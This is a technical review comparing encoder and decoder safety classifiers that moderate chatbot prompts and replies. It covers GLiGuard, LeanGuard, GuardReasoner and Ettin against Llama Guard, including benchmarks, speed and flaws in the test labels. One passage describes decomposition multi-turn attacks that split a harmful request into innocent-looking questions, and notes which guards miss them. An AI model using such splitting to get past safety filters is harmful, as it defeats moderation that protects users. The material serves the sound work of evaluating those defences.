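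The SafeRLHF scores are hard to trust. Fastino lists 57.6 for NemoGuard, but Lek and colleagues measured 92.4. Fastino lists 64.2 for WildGuard, while *Opir* (Stepanov and Smechov, 2026) reports a macro F1 equivalent to 92.0. Different metrics are unlikely to explain gaps this large, so the papers probably use different versions of the dataset or its labels. If Fastino took the decoders' scores from earlier papers and tested GLiGuard on another version, the 14-point lead is weak evidence that GLiGuard is more accurate.

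Stepanov and Smechov tested GLiGuard alongside their own encoder, Opir, and four decoders with 7 or 8 billion parameters. The table gives macro F1 on a scale from 0 to 1. The first two columns are averages calculated from their results on the Aegis, WildGuard and PolyGuard sets, and the average for replies also includes SafeRLHF. The last column covers all 12 of their tests.

| Guard model | Prompts, three sets | Replies, four sets | All 12 tests |
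|---|---|---|---|
| GLiGuard | 0.84 | 0.69 | 0.69 |
| WildGuard | 0.82 | 0.85 | 0.76 |
| Qwen3Guard 8B | 0.88 | 0.76 | 0.75 |
| PolyGuard 7B | 0.88 | 0.87 | 0.79 |
| Nemotron Safety Guard 8B | 0.85 | 0.86 | 0.81 |
| Opir, largest version | 0.91 | 0.84 | 0.80 |

On prompts, GLiGuard again performs about as well as the decoders. On replies it scores below all four, and it loses its lead on SafeRLHF, where it scores 0.75 and WildGuard scores 0.92. Stepanov and Smechov make a competing product, and a different input format or combining rule could have lowered GLiGuard's scores. But the weakness on replies also fits Fastino's own results when SafeRLHF is excluded.

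Opir's results suggest that encoders as such aren't the problem. Its largest version scores 0.84 on replies, close to WildGuard's score, and nearly equals the best decoder over all 12 tests. These results also need some caution, because Opir's training data includes parts of the Aegis 2.0 and WildGuard training sets. Its 0.98 on WildGuard prompts is surprisingly high for a dataset on which human annotators often disagreed, and might reflect overlap between training and test examples.

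### How much faster it is

Fastino reports up to 16 times the throughput and one-seventeenth of the delay. It ran its test on one Nvidia A100 GPU with 80 GB of memory, using a standard software library for the decoders rather than a server optimised for language models. Stepanov and Smechov ran the decoders on such a server, vLLM, but did not record their hardware, so only comparisons within each test are meaningful. The table shows the typical delay for one message, in milliseconds.

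| Guard model | Fastino, 64 tokens | Fastino, 1,024 tokens | Opir test, 64 tokens | Opir test, 1,024 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GLiGuard 0.3B | 26 | 73 | 11 | 29 |
| Qwen3Guard 8B | 426 | 486 | 89 | 91 |
| WildGuard 7B | not tested | not tested | 243 | 243 |
| ShieldGemma 27B | 85 | 314 | not tested | not tested |

On short messages, GLiGuard was 16 times faster than Qwen3Guard in Fastino's test and 8 times faster in the other test. On long messages, it was about 7 and 3 times faster, respectively. However, Qwen3Guard, the decoder, can have higher throughput on long messages. With messages of 1,024 tokens, it processed 65 a second on vLLM, compared with 43 for GLiGuard. On short messages, GLiGuard processed 450 a second, compared with 76 for Qwen3Guard.

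Much of the remaining speed gap comes from generating text. ShieldGemma has 90 times as many parameters as GLiGuard but took only about three times as long on short messages, because it outputs a single word. Qwen3Guard is smaller than ShieldGemma but is slower, because it writes out several labels.

GLiGuard has a clearer advantage when an operator wants many labels, because it scores them all in one pass. Llama Guard and Shieldstral need a separate run for each category.

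### Whether it can handle a new category

An operator can add a fifteenth harm, such as vaping advice, and GLiGuard will return a score for it, but that score isn't necessarily useful. *GLiGuard* describes how to combine the supported tasks and labels, and leaves tests of other schemas to future work. The launch post says decoders can adapt to new policies and harm categories, unlike encoders that choose from a fixed set of labels. Fastino's *GLiNER2-Guardrails-PII-Multi*, a later model that also finds personal data and works in seven languages, likewise lets users choose any subset of its supported labels.

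During training, Fastino shuffled the labels and dropped each one with 15% probability. Like Meta's deletions from Llama Guard's list, this prepares the model for a shorter or reordered list but not for unfamiliar category names. Mistral tested Shieldstral on categories with new names and boundaries, but Fastino reports no comparable test.

GLiGuard's accuracy in assigning its 14 harm categories is also uncertain. GPT-4.1 chose the category labels for the training data, so GLiGuard learned GPT-4.1's interpretation of each harm. The F1 scores in Fastino's comparison measure only how well a model classifies text as safe or unsafe, not whether it picks the right category.

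Stepanov and Smechov tested how well GLiGuard assigns categories on 17 datasets and parts of datasets. It chose the right category 40% of the time on average, compared with 54% for the largest Opir model. Its accuracy was 70% on SimpleSafetyTests but only 25% on Aegis and 17% on HarmBench prompts. These datasets use different harm categories from GLiGuard's list, so unfamiliar categories may have caused some of the errors. They didn't test any decoders, so the results don't show whether one would have done better.

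### What GLiNER Guard shows about new labels

The clearest evidence on transfer comes from a separate team's paper, *GLiNER Guard* (Minko, Sadiekh and Kokuykin, 2026), also published in May. It presents three encoders for safety classification and detecting personal data. Confusingly, the team also shortens the name to GLiGuard.

The two compact models have about 146 million parameters each and start from a general multilingual encoder that had not been trained to use label names. The uni-encoder processes labels and text together, as Fastino's model does. The bi-encoder processes them separately, so an operator whose labels rarely change can encode them once and reuse the results. The third model, Omni, has 209 million parameters and starts from GLiNER2. All three were trained on the same 467,273 examples.

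Minko and colleagues then tested the models on tasks unrelated to safety. In Banking77, a model identifies which of 77 purposes a bank customer's message has. In SST-2, it decides whether a film review is positive or negative, and in CrossNER, it finds names of unfamiliar types, such as musical instruments. The safety column gives the average F1 over five tests of prompts and replies.

| Model | Safety, F1 | Banking77, accuracy | SST-2, accuracy | CrossNER, F1 |
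|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uni-encoder | 73.8 | 8% | 62% | 13.6 |
| Bi-encoder | 74.3 | 1% | 50% | 14.7 |
| Omni | 76.9 | 59% | 74% | 51.4 |
| GLiNER2, without safety training | 66.6 | 70% | 86% | 59.0 |

The bi-encoder did no better than guessing on Banking77 and SST-2, and the uni-encoder was only slightly better. Both models accept any label and are useful for moderation, but they can't apply labels far from those they were trained on. Omni kept most of GLiNER2's ability, probably because it started from a model that had already learned to match text with many kinds of label. The models also have different encoders, so the starting point may not explain the whole difference.

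It therefore matters which model GLiGuard started from. Fastino's paper says it was DeBERTa-v3-base, a general encoder, but its launch post says it was a GLiNER2 model. GLiGuard may have kept some of GLiNER2's ability to use new labels if the post is right, but it may be closer to the compact models if the paper is right.

None of these tests includes a new category of harm. Even the compact models might do better on advice about evading sanctions than on questions about bank cards, because such advice is more like a guard's training data. GLiNER2's safety results come closest to testing a new category, because it had no safety fine-tuning. It scored 71.4 on Aegis 2.0 prompts, almost the same as Llama Guard 4's 71.5 in this comparison. But if half the prompts are harmful, a classifier that flags everything scores 67, so neither result is impressive. On PolyGuard's replies, GLiNER2 scored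 only 29.9.

### Sending uncertain cases to a decoder

GLiNER Guard's models are also much weaker on replies than on prompts. On PolyGuard's multilingual replies, they scored between 48.5 and 58.9, compared with 66.1 for WildGuard and 79.2 for YuFeng-XGuard, a decoder with 8 billion parameters. Minko and colleagues attribute the gap partly to the encoders' short context. They trained the models on inputs of at most 384 tokens, and many chatbot replies are longer.

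Their remedy is a cascade in which the uni-encoder classifies the cases where its confidence is high and passes the rest to YuFeng-XGuard. The table shows F1 on PolyGuard at two confidence thresholds.

| System | Prompts passed on | F1, prompts | Replies passed on | F1, replies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uni-encoder alone | 0% | 66.2 | 0% | 49.1 |
| Cascade, threshold 0.95 | 43% | 77.4 | 35% | 65.0 |
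| Cascade, threshold 0.99 | 62% | 81.1 | 58% | 70.2 |
| YuFeng-XGuard alone | 100% | 85.8 | 100% | 79.2 |

The lower threshold closes a little over half of the gap on both prompts and replies while sending 35–43% of cases to the decoder. Even when the decoder handles 58% of replies, the cascade remains 9 points behind the decoder alone, so the encoder must be making many mistakes with more than 99% confidence. Better calibration would help more than a stricter threshold, which mainly sends more cases to the decoder.

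## LeanGuard: an encoder and decoders trained on the same data

GLiGuard and WildGuard share most of their training data, but they differ in size, pretraining and some of their labels, so a gap between their scores could have several causes. Most other released guards have even less in common. To isolate one design choice, researchers have to train models that differ only in that choice.

In June 2026, Na published a test of this kind for written reasoning and a looser comparison of decoders with an encoder named LeanGuard. All the models were trained on the same data as GuardReasoner, a decoder that writes its reasoning before each verdict.

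### GuardReasoner's training data

GuardReasoner comes in sizes of 1, 3 and 8 billion parameters, all based on Llama. *GuardReasoner* reports 127,544 training examples, and Na reports 127,465. About 68% of the examples come from WildGuard's training set, 21% from BeaverTails, and the rest from Aegis and ToxicChat.

These datasets had labels but no reasoning, so the team had GPT-4o write it. GPT-4o received the prompt, the reply and the correct labels, and wrote an average of 3.6 short steps leading to those labels. For a question about killing a Python process, it would be given the label "unharmful" and only have to explain why. GuardReasoner learns to imitate these explanations, but in use it has to write them without being given the labels.

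In the first stage of training, the model learns to reproduce the reasoning and the labels. In the second, it generates several outputs for each training message and, where some are right and others wrong, learns to prefer a right one. Messages it often gets wrong carry more weight. The second stage favours reasoning that ends in the correct label, whether or not the steps are sound.

### Removing the reasoning

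Na trained two versions of a Llama decoder with 1.24 billion parameters, one on the reasoning and labels and the other on the labels alone. Na did the same with T5, an encoder-decoder, which reads its input in both directions but writes its output one token at a time. To make LeanGuard, Na trained ModernBERT, an encoder with 395 million parameters, on the labels alone.

The scores below are average F1 over GuardReasoner's 13 tests of prompts, replies and refusals.

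| Model | Trained with reasoning | Trained on labels only |
|---|---|---|
| Llama decoder, 1.24B | 81.35 | 81.42 |
| T5 encoder-decoder | 72.97 | 80.02 |
| ModernBERT encoder, 395M (LeanGuard) | – | 82.90 |
| Released GuardReasoner 1B | 82.05 | – |
| Released GuardReasoner 3B | 82.50 | – |

Reasoning made no measurable difference to the Llama decoder. Its scores with and without reasoning differed by 0.07 points, much less than the variation of about 0.26 points between training runs of the encoder. Na reached the same conclusion with a 3B decoder. T5 scored 7 points lower with reasoning, perhaps because it generated poor reasoning and based its answers on it.

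Sreedhar, Rebedea and Parisien (2025) at NVIDIA had run a similar test a year earlier in *Safety Through Reasoning*. They fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B on WildGuard's data and measured an F1 on standard safety tests of 0.841 with reasoning and 0.832 without. A single model trained to work both ways, with a marker in the input to turn reasoning on or off, scored 0.846 with reasoning and 0.847 without. Training on examples with reasoning may therefore help slightly, even if the model writes no reasoning in use. A model that wrote one sentence of reasoning scored the same as one that wrote about 300 tokens.

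*Robust and Efficient Guardrails with Latent Reasoning* describes CoLaGuard, which keeps some of the extra computation but drops the text. It learns from GuardReasoner's data to replace the written steps with six hidden ones, in which the model feeds its internal activations back in as input instead of producing a word. The 8B version runs 12.9 times faster than GuardReasoner 8B, and its F1 on prompts, weighted by dataset size, is 79.8, compared with GuardReasoner's 80.8. This fits Na's result, although a model trained only on labels doesn't need the hidden steps.

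### Why GuardReasoner's own test disagrees

*GuardReasoner* reports a large benefit from reasoning. It compares Llama models trained on the original labels from its four sources with models that had completed the first stage of reasoning training. Each cell gives F1 without reasoning, then with it.

| Size | Prompts | Replies | Refusals | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1B | 70.7 → 78.6 | 78.0 → 78.5 | 68.1 → 86.0 | 74.7 → 81.0 |
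| 3B | 78.1 → 80.0 | 66.8 → 79.3 | 73.4 → 86.5 | 72.7 → 81.9 |
| 8B | 66.1 → 80.4 | 79.8 → 80.0 | 56.6 → 89.6 | 67.5 → 83.3 |

The models with reasoning improve steadily with size, but the label-only models' scores are erratic, and the largest one has the lowest average. It scored 56.6 on refusals, while another 8B model the team trained on WildGuard's labels alone scored 87.7. More labelled data shouldn't lower the score by 31 points, so there was probably a problem with the mixed labels or the output format.

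On replies, where the 1B and 8B label-only models did well, reasoning added less than half a point. Na's label-only decoder, trained on almost the same examples as GuardReasoner's label-only 1B model, averaged 81.4, nearly 7 points higher. The large benefit in GuardReasoner's test therefore reflects its weak baseline more than the effect of reasoning.

### Recall at a strict false-positive rate

Na also set each model's threshold so that it flagged at most 1% of safe items. At that limit, LeanGuard caught 44.8% of the harmful items and the reasoning guard caught 10.1%. If 50 of 1,000 messages were harmful, LeanGuard would catch about 22 and the reasoning guard about five, with at most nine false alarms each.

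LeanGuard is an encoder and writes no reasoning, so either difference could explain the gap. At Apple, Chegini, Kazemi and colleagues (2025) separated the two in *Reasoning's Razor*. They fine-tuned Llama 3 8B on GuardReasoner's data, then had the model either write its reasoning before the label or give the label immediately. The figures are averages over nine tests of prompts and replies.

| Measure | With reasoning | Without reasoning |
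|---|---|---|
| Accuracy at the normal threshold | 80.6% | 76.9% |
| Recall at a 1% false-positive rate | 13.8% | 40.0% |
| Recall at a 3% false-positive rate | 32.2% | 54.8% |
| Recall at a 5% false-positive rate | 46.0% | 62.6% |

A decoder without reasoning caught 40.0% of the harmful items at the 1% limit, not far below LeanGuard's 44.8%, although the two studies used somewhat different tests. So most of LeanGuard's advantage over the reasoning guard seems to come from leaving out the reasoning, which a decoder can also do.

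This happens because reasoning pushes nearly all scores close to 0 or 1, as it does with gpt-oss-safeguard. Apple's model caught 78% of the harmful replies in XSTest without reasoning and none with it. XSTest has only a few hundred safe replies, so about four very confident mistakes use up the 1% allowance.

Chegini and colleagues tried two remedies. They instructed the model to flag a message only if it was at least 90% certain. For QwQ-32B, a general reasoning model, this raised recall on ToxicChat from 21.5% to 40.1% at the 1% limit, but answering without reasoning still worked better overall. They also averaged the scores from answering with and without reasoning. With Qwen2.5-7B, this gave a recall of 34.3% on the safety tests, compared with 33.5% without reasoning. A gain of less than one point would give an operator little reason to pay for reasoning.

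The accuracy figures don't contradict Na's result, although they seem to favour reasoning. Apple's model was trained on examples that included reasoning, so it wasn't trained to answer immediately. When it did, its accuracy was about 3 points lower than the original Llama model's. Na's label-only decoder was trained to answer directly, which makes it the fairer comparison for a developer deciding how to train a guard.

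### Whether the verdict comes before the reasoning

Na attributes the lack of benefit to the guard forming a verdict as soon as it has read the message, then writing reasoning to justify it. GuardReasoner's training would encourage this, because GPT-4o wrote the example reasoning to support a label it already had.

Na first argues from information theory that the guard's reasoning can't contain any information about the correct label that the message lacks, because the guard produces the reasoning from the message. But the reasoning might still make the label easier to work out. Most people need to write out the steps of 37 × 48 to get the answer, even though the steps add no information to the question. Na therefore also measured how the model behaves.

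Na had the guard write its reasoning several times for each message and took a majority vote over the verdicts. The vote changed the verdict on only 5.08% of messages. This shows that the verdicts are stable, but not that the guard reached them before reasoning. It could need the reasoning to reach a verdict and still reach the same one each time.

In the other, Na used a linear probe, a simple classifier that takes a model's internal numbers as input. Na trained it at the point where the guard gives its verdict, then applied it to earlier points in the reasoning. The probe's average confidence in "harmful" was about 0.67 both early in the reasoning and at the verdict. This is better evidence that the guard's verdict is set from the start, but the average could stay the same even if confidence rose for some messages and fell for others.

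Chegini and colleagues found that the probability of "unsafe" does rise during reasoning for some messages. They stopped the reasoning after each token and had the model give its label. For one safe message from ToxicChat, the probability rose from 9% to 99% as an untuned Llama 8B reasoned. It also rose on average across all the safe messages that models ended up flagging, including those flagged by the model fine-tuned on GuardReasoner's data. Part of this average rise is a selection effect, since the average includes only messages that finished with a high probability. But for the message that started at 9%, the model clearly had no initial "unsafe" verdict for its reasoning to justify.

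Reasoning can also correct mistakes. Before fine-tuning, Llama 8B wrongly flagged 1,095 safe items when it answered immediately. When it reasoned first, it cleared 705 of them but wrongly flagged 63 others. Na's account may therefore fit guards trained on GPT-4o's explanations better than reasoning in general. It may not apply to a model such as OpenAI's Safety Reasoner, which was rewarded for correct labels and had no written explanations to imitate.

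Removing the reasoning didn't lower accuracy in Na's test, but it does remove the explanation, which a moderator may want when a user appeals. Na suggests producing one only on request. *Efficient Safety Guardrails through Latent Dual-Hypothesis Reasoning with On-Demand Trace Reconstruction* (Islam, Alam and Surdeanu, 2026) presents a guard that does this. It reasons in hidden steps, which it can turn into text, and runs 19.4 times faster than the reasoning model it learned from. The text closely resembles that model's reasoning, but it may not give the real basis for the guard's verdict.

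### Errors in the training labels

Na tested LeanGuard's robustness by randomly flipping some of the training labels. The F1 of one training run fell from 83.04 to 82.16 with 10% of the labels wrong, and to 80.56 with 30% wrong. The label-only T5 model fell from 80.02 to 75.43 with 30% wrong.

LeanGuard thus lost 2.5 points when trained with about 38,000 wrong labels. But random errors are a fairly mild test because they tend to cancel out. If 30% of the labels on requests for phishing emails are wrong, the model can still learn from the other 70% that such requests are harmful. Real annotators make systematic mistakes, such as consistently marking questions about drug doses as harmful, and a model would learn those.

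The test also provides little evidence about reasoning, because it compares only an encoder with an encoder-decoder, and Na didn't train a reasoning guard on the corrupted labels. Na argues that such a guard would justify its wrong initial classifications instead of correcting them. That is plausible, particularly if GPT-4o had written explanations for the wrong labels.

### How much the encoder itself contributes

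The reasoning test is well controlled because the two Llama decoders differ only in whether they learned to reason. The comparison between LeanGuard and the decoders is much looser. LeanGuard scored 1.5 points higher than the label-only decoder with about a third of the parameters, but several things besides the architecture could have caused this:

- **Pretraining:** ModernBERT and Llama learned from different text before Na fine-tuned them, and they learned different tasks.
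- **Size:** The decoder has about three times as many parameters, which should have helped it.
- **Fine-tuning method:** Na trained all of the encoder's parameters but used LoRA for the decoder. LoRA leaves the original parameters unchanged and trains a small number of added ones, which may have held the decoder back.

Small changes in training can also make two versions of the same encoder differ by as much as its lead over the decoder. The encoder's score rose to 83.37 when Na trained it for longer, and fell to 81.83 with a different loss function (the measure of error that training minimises).

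Na acknowledges that the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the encoder's two-way attention, and presents LeanGuard as evidence that a small model can be good enough, which the results support. To compare the architectures themselves, researchers need encoders and decoders with matching pretraining, such as the Ettin models.

Na estimates that LeanGuard needs about a hundredth of the reasoning guard's computation. A label-only decoder would also avoid much of this computation, because it doesn't write reasoning either. The difference in running time can be smaller than the difference in computation on a busy server, which processes many messages at once. In GuardReasoner's tests on such a server, the 1B model took 26.6 milliseconds per query with reasoning and 8.4 without.

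LeanGuard also reads at most 512 tokens. Na found this sufficient for the public tests, where most texts are short or show the harm early. In a longer chatbot reply, it would miss harmful instructions near the end unless the operator split the text into parts.

### Tests that share a source with the training data

Six of the 13 tests come from the same datasets as the training examples. The average gives equal weight to prompts, replies and refusals, and weights the tests within each group by size. The last column, calculated from those sizes, shows how much of each group's weight belongs to those six tests.

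| Group | Same source as the training data | Other sources | Weight of familiar datasets |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompts | ToxicChat, Aegis, WildGuardTest | OpenAI Moderation, SimpleSafetyTests, HarmBench | 71% |
| Replies | BeaverTails, WildGuardTest | SafeRLHF, HarmBench, XSTest | 61% |
| Refusals | WildGuardTest | XSTest | 78% |

SafeRLHF is a borderline case. *GuardReasoner* lists the SafeRLHF training set among its data sources, but the other four sources account for all 127,544 examples. The same group published SafeRLHF and BeaverTails, so the two datasets may still be similar.

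Familiar datasets make up 70% of the average, and WildGuardTest alone makes up 42%, so the scores mostly measure how well a model learns these datasets' labelling standards. This doesn't favour either version of the Llama decoder, since both had the same training examples. But it leaves open whether reasoning helps more on unfamiliar data, and whether an encoder or a decoder performs better on it.

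LeanGuard matches or beats GuardReasoner 1B on nine of the 13 tests. One of its losses is on HarmBench replies, an unfamiliar dataset, where it scores 81.6 to GuardReasoner's 84.5.

### New policies and harder rules

Na did not test any unseen policies. Every test involves classifying a text as harmful or not, or a reply as a refusal or not. LeanGuard takes no policy as input, so adding a new rule requires new labels and retraining. Na considers this a small burden because LeanGuard reached 81.43 with a quarter of the data, but that is still about 32,000 labelled examples.

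Na expects reasoning to help when a decision takes several steps, for example when the guard has to combine rules or look something up. A policy might allow medical advice only when a verified doctor gives it to an adult patient. The guard would then have to check whether the text is medical advice, who is giving it and who is receiving it.

Na argues that on the standard tests, by contrast, the decision is simple. A single weighted sum of the encoder's activations ranks a random harmful text above a random harmless one about 93% of the time. This is weak evidence that the task itself is simple, because training a classifier on the labels tends to make its activations separable in this way.

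NVIDIA's experiment gives better support for Na's prediction. Sreedhar and colleagues also tested their 8B models on two sets of custom policies. Reasoning raised F1 only from 0.871 to 0.876 on DynaGuardrail, which includes bans on financial and tax advice. It raised F1 from 0.818 to 0.882 on CoSA, where a policy can contradict what the model learned in training, for instance by allowing slurs in a game. One-sentence reasoning reached only 0.837 on CoSA, so the longer reasoning seems to have helped there.

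Suitable training data helped on CoSA too. A reasoning model trained on 5,000 WildGuard examples scored 0.862. The score rose to 0.909 when the researchers added dialogues in which the model had to judge whether a chatbot stayed within the topics its instructions allowed. These dialogues give the model practice in applying a different set of rules each time, though they aren't about safety.

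## Ettin classifiers against Llama Guard and prompted judges

LeanGuard scored higher than a decoder three times its size, but the two models had learned from different text before Na fine-tuned them. *Seq vs Seq* (Weller, Ricci and colleagues, 2025) removed that difference by training matched pairs of encoders and decoders, called Ettin. In June 2026, researchers at the consulting firm PwC turned two Ettin encoders into safety classifiers. They compared these classifiers with Llama Guard 3 and 4 and with prompted judges, which are general language models that follow written instructions for deciding whether a chatbot's reply is harmful. The encoders scored above both Llama Guards and below the best prompted judges, but the labels behind these scores are doubtful.

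### Encoders and decoders trained alike

The Ettin models come in six sizes, each with an encoder and a decoder that have the same number of layers and were trained on the same text, up to 2 trillion tokens. The two differ only in the direction of attention and the training task. The encoder learns to fill in masked tokens, while the decoder learns to predict the next token.

Weller and colleagues fine-tuned every model on MNLI, a standard test of whether one sentence entails another, contradicts it or does neither. Both this task and judging a reply to a prompt depend on how two texts relate. The table shows accuracy in per cent.

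| Parameters | Encoder | Decoder |
|---|---|---|
| 17 million | 79.5 | 77.6 |
| 32 million | 83.4 | 80.4 |
| 68 million | 87.0 | 83.9 |
| 150 million | 89.2 | 85.6 |
| 400 million | 91.3 | 88.2 |
| 1 billion | 91.8 | 89.9 |

The encoder scores 2 to 4 points higher than the decoder at every size. Among the smallest models, a decoder twice the size matches the encoder. But only the 1-billion-parameter decoder beats the 150-million-parameter encoder, and no decoder in the set matches the 400-million-parameter encoder.

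This pattern may not hold for guards with 7 or 8 billion parameters. The gap narrows at 1 billion, and the team trained both models of that size on only a third of the data because it lacked computing power.

The Ettin team also tried turning decoders into encoders by training them to predict hidden words for another 50 billion tokens. This didn't help on MNLI, where the converted 400-million-parameter decoder scored 87.6, slightly below the original. On generative tasks, the 400-million-parameter decoder averaged 53.1 and the encoder 48.2.

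These results make it more plausible that LeanGuard led partly because it is an encoder. They don't show that encoders are better at moderation, because MNLI is not a safety task. They also don't measure zero-shot performance, since every model learned MNLI from labelled examples.

### How PwC trained and tested its classifiers

The PwC study covers 563,216 question-answer pairs from 16 chat models and 14 datasets. Some questions are single requests, and others come at the end of multi-turn attacks, which work towards a harmful answer over several messages.

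Seven judges labelled the pairs: Llama Guard 3, Llama Guard 4, a judge based on Anthropic's Claude, and four judges that follow the methods of the safety benchmarks AILuminate, JailbreakBench, SORRY-Bench and StrongREJECT. The researchers fine-tuned Ettin encoders with 150 and 400 million parameters to predict the majority vote, then tested the encoders on 42,899 conversations from datasets not used in training.

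The last column of the table shows what each F1 would be if half the conversations were harmful and the error rates stayed the same. It is calculated from the published precision and recall.

| Classifier | F1 | Precision | Recall | Share flagged | F1 if half were harmful |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AILuminate judge | 0.767 | 0.743 | 0.792 | 5.1% | 0.88 |
| SORRY-Bench judge | 0.706 | 0.585 | 0.888 | 7.3% | 0.93 |
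| JailbreakBench judge | 0.615 | 0.781 | 0.507 | 3.1% | 0.67 |
| Ettin-150M | 0.547 | 0.519 | 0.578 | 4.8% | 0.72 |
| Ettin-400M | 0.449 | 0.304 | 0.854 | 13.4% | 0.87 |
| Llama Guard 4 | 0.385 | 0.440 | 0.342 | 3.5% | 0.50 |
| Claude judge | 0.319 | 0.190 | 0.994 | 25.1% | 0.90 |
| Llama Guard 3 | 0.309 | 0.236 | 0.447 | 9.1% | 0.59 |
| StrongREJECT judge | 0.289 | 0.172 | 0.900 | 25.1% | 0.85 |

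By these labels, Ettin-150M is clearly better than Llama Guard 3, with higher recall and fewer false alarms. It flags about 2.7% of the safe conversations, close to Llama Guard 4's 2.2%, but catches 58% of the harmful ones, compared with 34% for Llama Guard 4.

Much of this lead may come from training on the judges' votes, since neither Llama Guard model was trained on them. The researchers also tuned the encoders' thresholds on validation data but used the Llama Guard models' yes/no answers as they were. In Mishra and colleagues' study, fine-tuning on the target labels put Llama Guard 3 ahead of all three encoders. The PwC study did not include the matching Ettin decoders, which would have allowed a fairer test of architecture.

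### Why the larger encoder has the lower F1

Ettin-400M flags many more conversations than Ettin-150M, so it misses far fewer harmful ones but raises more false alarms, and its F1 is about ten points lower. About 48 in every 1,000 test conversations count as harmful. Ettin-150M catches 28 of them and raises 26 false alarms, while Ettin-400M catches 41 and raises 94.

If half of the conversations were harmful, the false alarms would weigh less and Ettin-400M would have the higher F1, 0.87 against 0.72.

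The two models may differ less than their F1 scores suggest. Given a random harmful conversation and a random safe one, Ettin-150M scores the harmful one higher 93.9% of the time and Ettin-400M 92.9% of the time. They rank conversations about equally well, so most of the difference in recall probably comes from where the researchers set the thresholds. An operator could lower the smaller model's threshold to bring its recall closer to the larger model's.

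The researchers recommend encoders as a first filter, with decoders judging the harder cases. Recall matters most for a first filter, because the decoder judges only the conversations the filter flags. With these thresholds, Ettin-150M would miss 42% of the harmful conversations. Ettin-400M would miss 15% and send about one conversation in seven to the decoder.

### Multi-turn attacks

In a decomposition attack, the attacker splits a dangerous question into harmless-looking parts and asks them over several turns. Someone planning a burglary might ask which alarms a neighbourhood uses, then how those alarms detect movement, and then what makes them fail. The encoders receive only the last question and its answer, so they might classify the exchange as harmless.

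The smaller encoder missed about half of the harmful replies in decomposition attacks, its highest miss rate for any attack type. The researchers attribute this to the missing earlier turns. But the larger encoder also lacked those turns, and its miss rate was lowest on decomposition attacks, so missing context can't fully explain the smaller encoder's failures. The larger encoder's looser threshold probably explains part of that result.

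A developer could also give an encoder the missing context by putting the earlier turns into the input and training the classifier to use them. Weller and colleagues trained the Ettin models on texts of up to 8,000 tokens, enough for many whole conversations.

Both Llama Guard models missed more than half of the harmful replies in every type of attack, including single requests, so their low recall isn't specific to long conversations.

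### Speed and cost

The researchers measured speed on a cloud machine with eight Nvidia V100 GPUs, using 100 conversations from an Anthropic dataset of attempted attacks. The table shows conversations processed per second when the software handled 1, 8, 32 or 64 at a time.

| Classifier | 1 | 8 | 32 | 64 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ettin-150M | 63 | 245 | 211 | 172 |
| Ettin-400M | 50 | 101 | 81 | 67 |
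| Llama Guard 4 | 1.1 | 1.3 | 1.3 | 1.2 |

The study's headline figure, that Ettin-150M is 187 times as fast as Llama Guard 4, is for eight conversations at a time. With one at a time, Ettin-150M is 58 times as fast.

Llama Guard 4 seems to have run inefficiently in this test. A GPU can usually process several texts together much faster than one after another. Here, 64 conversations took about 53 seconds together, only slightly less than the roughly 58 seconds they would have taken one by one. The figures are therefore weak evidence of how fast the model would run on software built for serving language models. In the test by Stepanov and Smechov, which used such software, the 8-billion-parameter Qwen3Guard processed 76 short messages a second, although their hardware may have been faster.

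PwC's machine costs $22.03 an hour, so at the measured speeds a million checks would cost about $4,700 with Llama Guard 4 and $25 with Ettin-150M. But at the commercial price Zentropi lists for Llama Guard 4, a million checks of 600 tokens each would cost $108. The conversations may differ in length, but that is unlikely to explain a more than 40-fold difference in the cost of Llama Guard 4.

The encoder is still much cheaper. It can also run on an ordinary cloud processor that costs $0.25 an hour, where a 12-billion-parameter decoder would run very slowly.

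### What the test labels describe

The PwC researchers say that their test labels describe the prompts and not the replies. The published figures rule this out.

The share of conversations that count as harmful can be calculated from any one classifier's results by multiplying its precision by the share of conversations it flagged, then dividing by its recall. Precision times the share flagged is the share of all conversations that the classifier flagged correctly.

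- **AILuminate judge:** 0.743 × 5.1% / 0.792 = 4.8%
- **Ettin-400M:** 0.304 × 13.44% / 0.854 = 4.8%

The other classifiers give between 4.3% and 4.8%. About 2,050 of the 42,899 test conversations are therefore labelled harmful.

The prompts come from two collections, AILuminate and JailbreakBench. MLCommons released a public AILuminate set of 1,200 prompts, all written to test chatbots on its twelve hazards. *JailbreakBench* (Chao, Debenedetti and colleagues, 2024) introduced a common test for attacks on chatbots, with 100 harmful requests and 100 harmless ones on the same topics. If every prompt appeared equally often, about 93% of the conversations would start from a hazardous prompt. Even if all the conversations started from JailbreakBench prompts, the share would be 50%, ten times what the figures imply.

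The Claude judge flagged 25.1% of the conversations and caught 99.4% of the harmful ones. This would be impossible if half of the conversations were harmful, because a judge that flagged 25.1% could then catch at most about half of the harmful ones.

A 5% harmful share makes sense for replies, because chatbots refuse most dangerous requests. In Mishra and colleagues' data, 3.66% of the replies were harmful. The two prompt collections can't have supplied harmfulness labels for the replies, because the replies came from PwC's 16 chat models. According to MLCommons' *Robust Assessment Standard*, when MLCommons runs AILuminate itself, a separate group of evaluator models identifies which replies violate the rules.

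### What this does to the ranking

If the labels described prompts rather than responses, the ranking would not show which judge classifies responses best. A judge that correctly labeled a refusal as safe would be marked wrong because the prompt was harmful, and the highest score would go to a judge that ignored the responses.

The labels most likely came from the same vote that labelled the training data. The researchers leave tests on human-curated data to future work, so humans probably didn't assign the labels. The published recalls are also consistent with a majority vote, which requires at least four of the seven judges. The recalls add up to 4.87, so on average about 4.9 judges flagged each harmful conversation.

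In that case, each judge helped set the labels it was scored against, and some had more influence than others. The Claude and StrongREJECT judges flag so much that they voted harmful on nearly every conversation that ended up with that label, so only two more votes were needed. The SORRY-Bench and AILuminate judges supplied those votes most often, with recalls of 89% and 79%, so they must often have decided the label. This would help put them at the top of the ranking whether or not their verdicts were right.

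The Ettin models were trained to predict the result of a vote but did not vote themselves. The two Llama Guards voted and were often in the minority, which shows that they apply a different standard from the other judges, but not which standard is closer to what a careful person would decide.

The ranking also depends on the share of conversations that are harmful. The Claude judge ranks seventh of the nine in the table by published F1, but would rank second if half of the conversations were harmful.

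### The high-confidence subset

The researchers also report results on the part of the test set where the judges largely agreed. The scores there are much higher.

| Classifier | F1, all conversations | F1, high-confidence subset |
|---|---|---|
| Claude judge | 0.319 | 0.999 |
| SORRY-Bench judge | 0.706 | 0.982 |
| AILuminate judge | 0.767 | 0.968 |
| StrongREJECT judge | 0.289 | 0.964 |
| Ettin-400M | 0.449 | 0.900 |
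| Ettin-150M | 0.547 | 0.853 |
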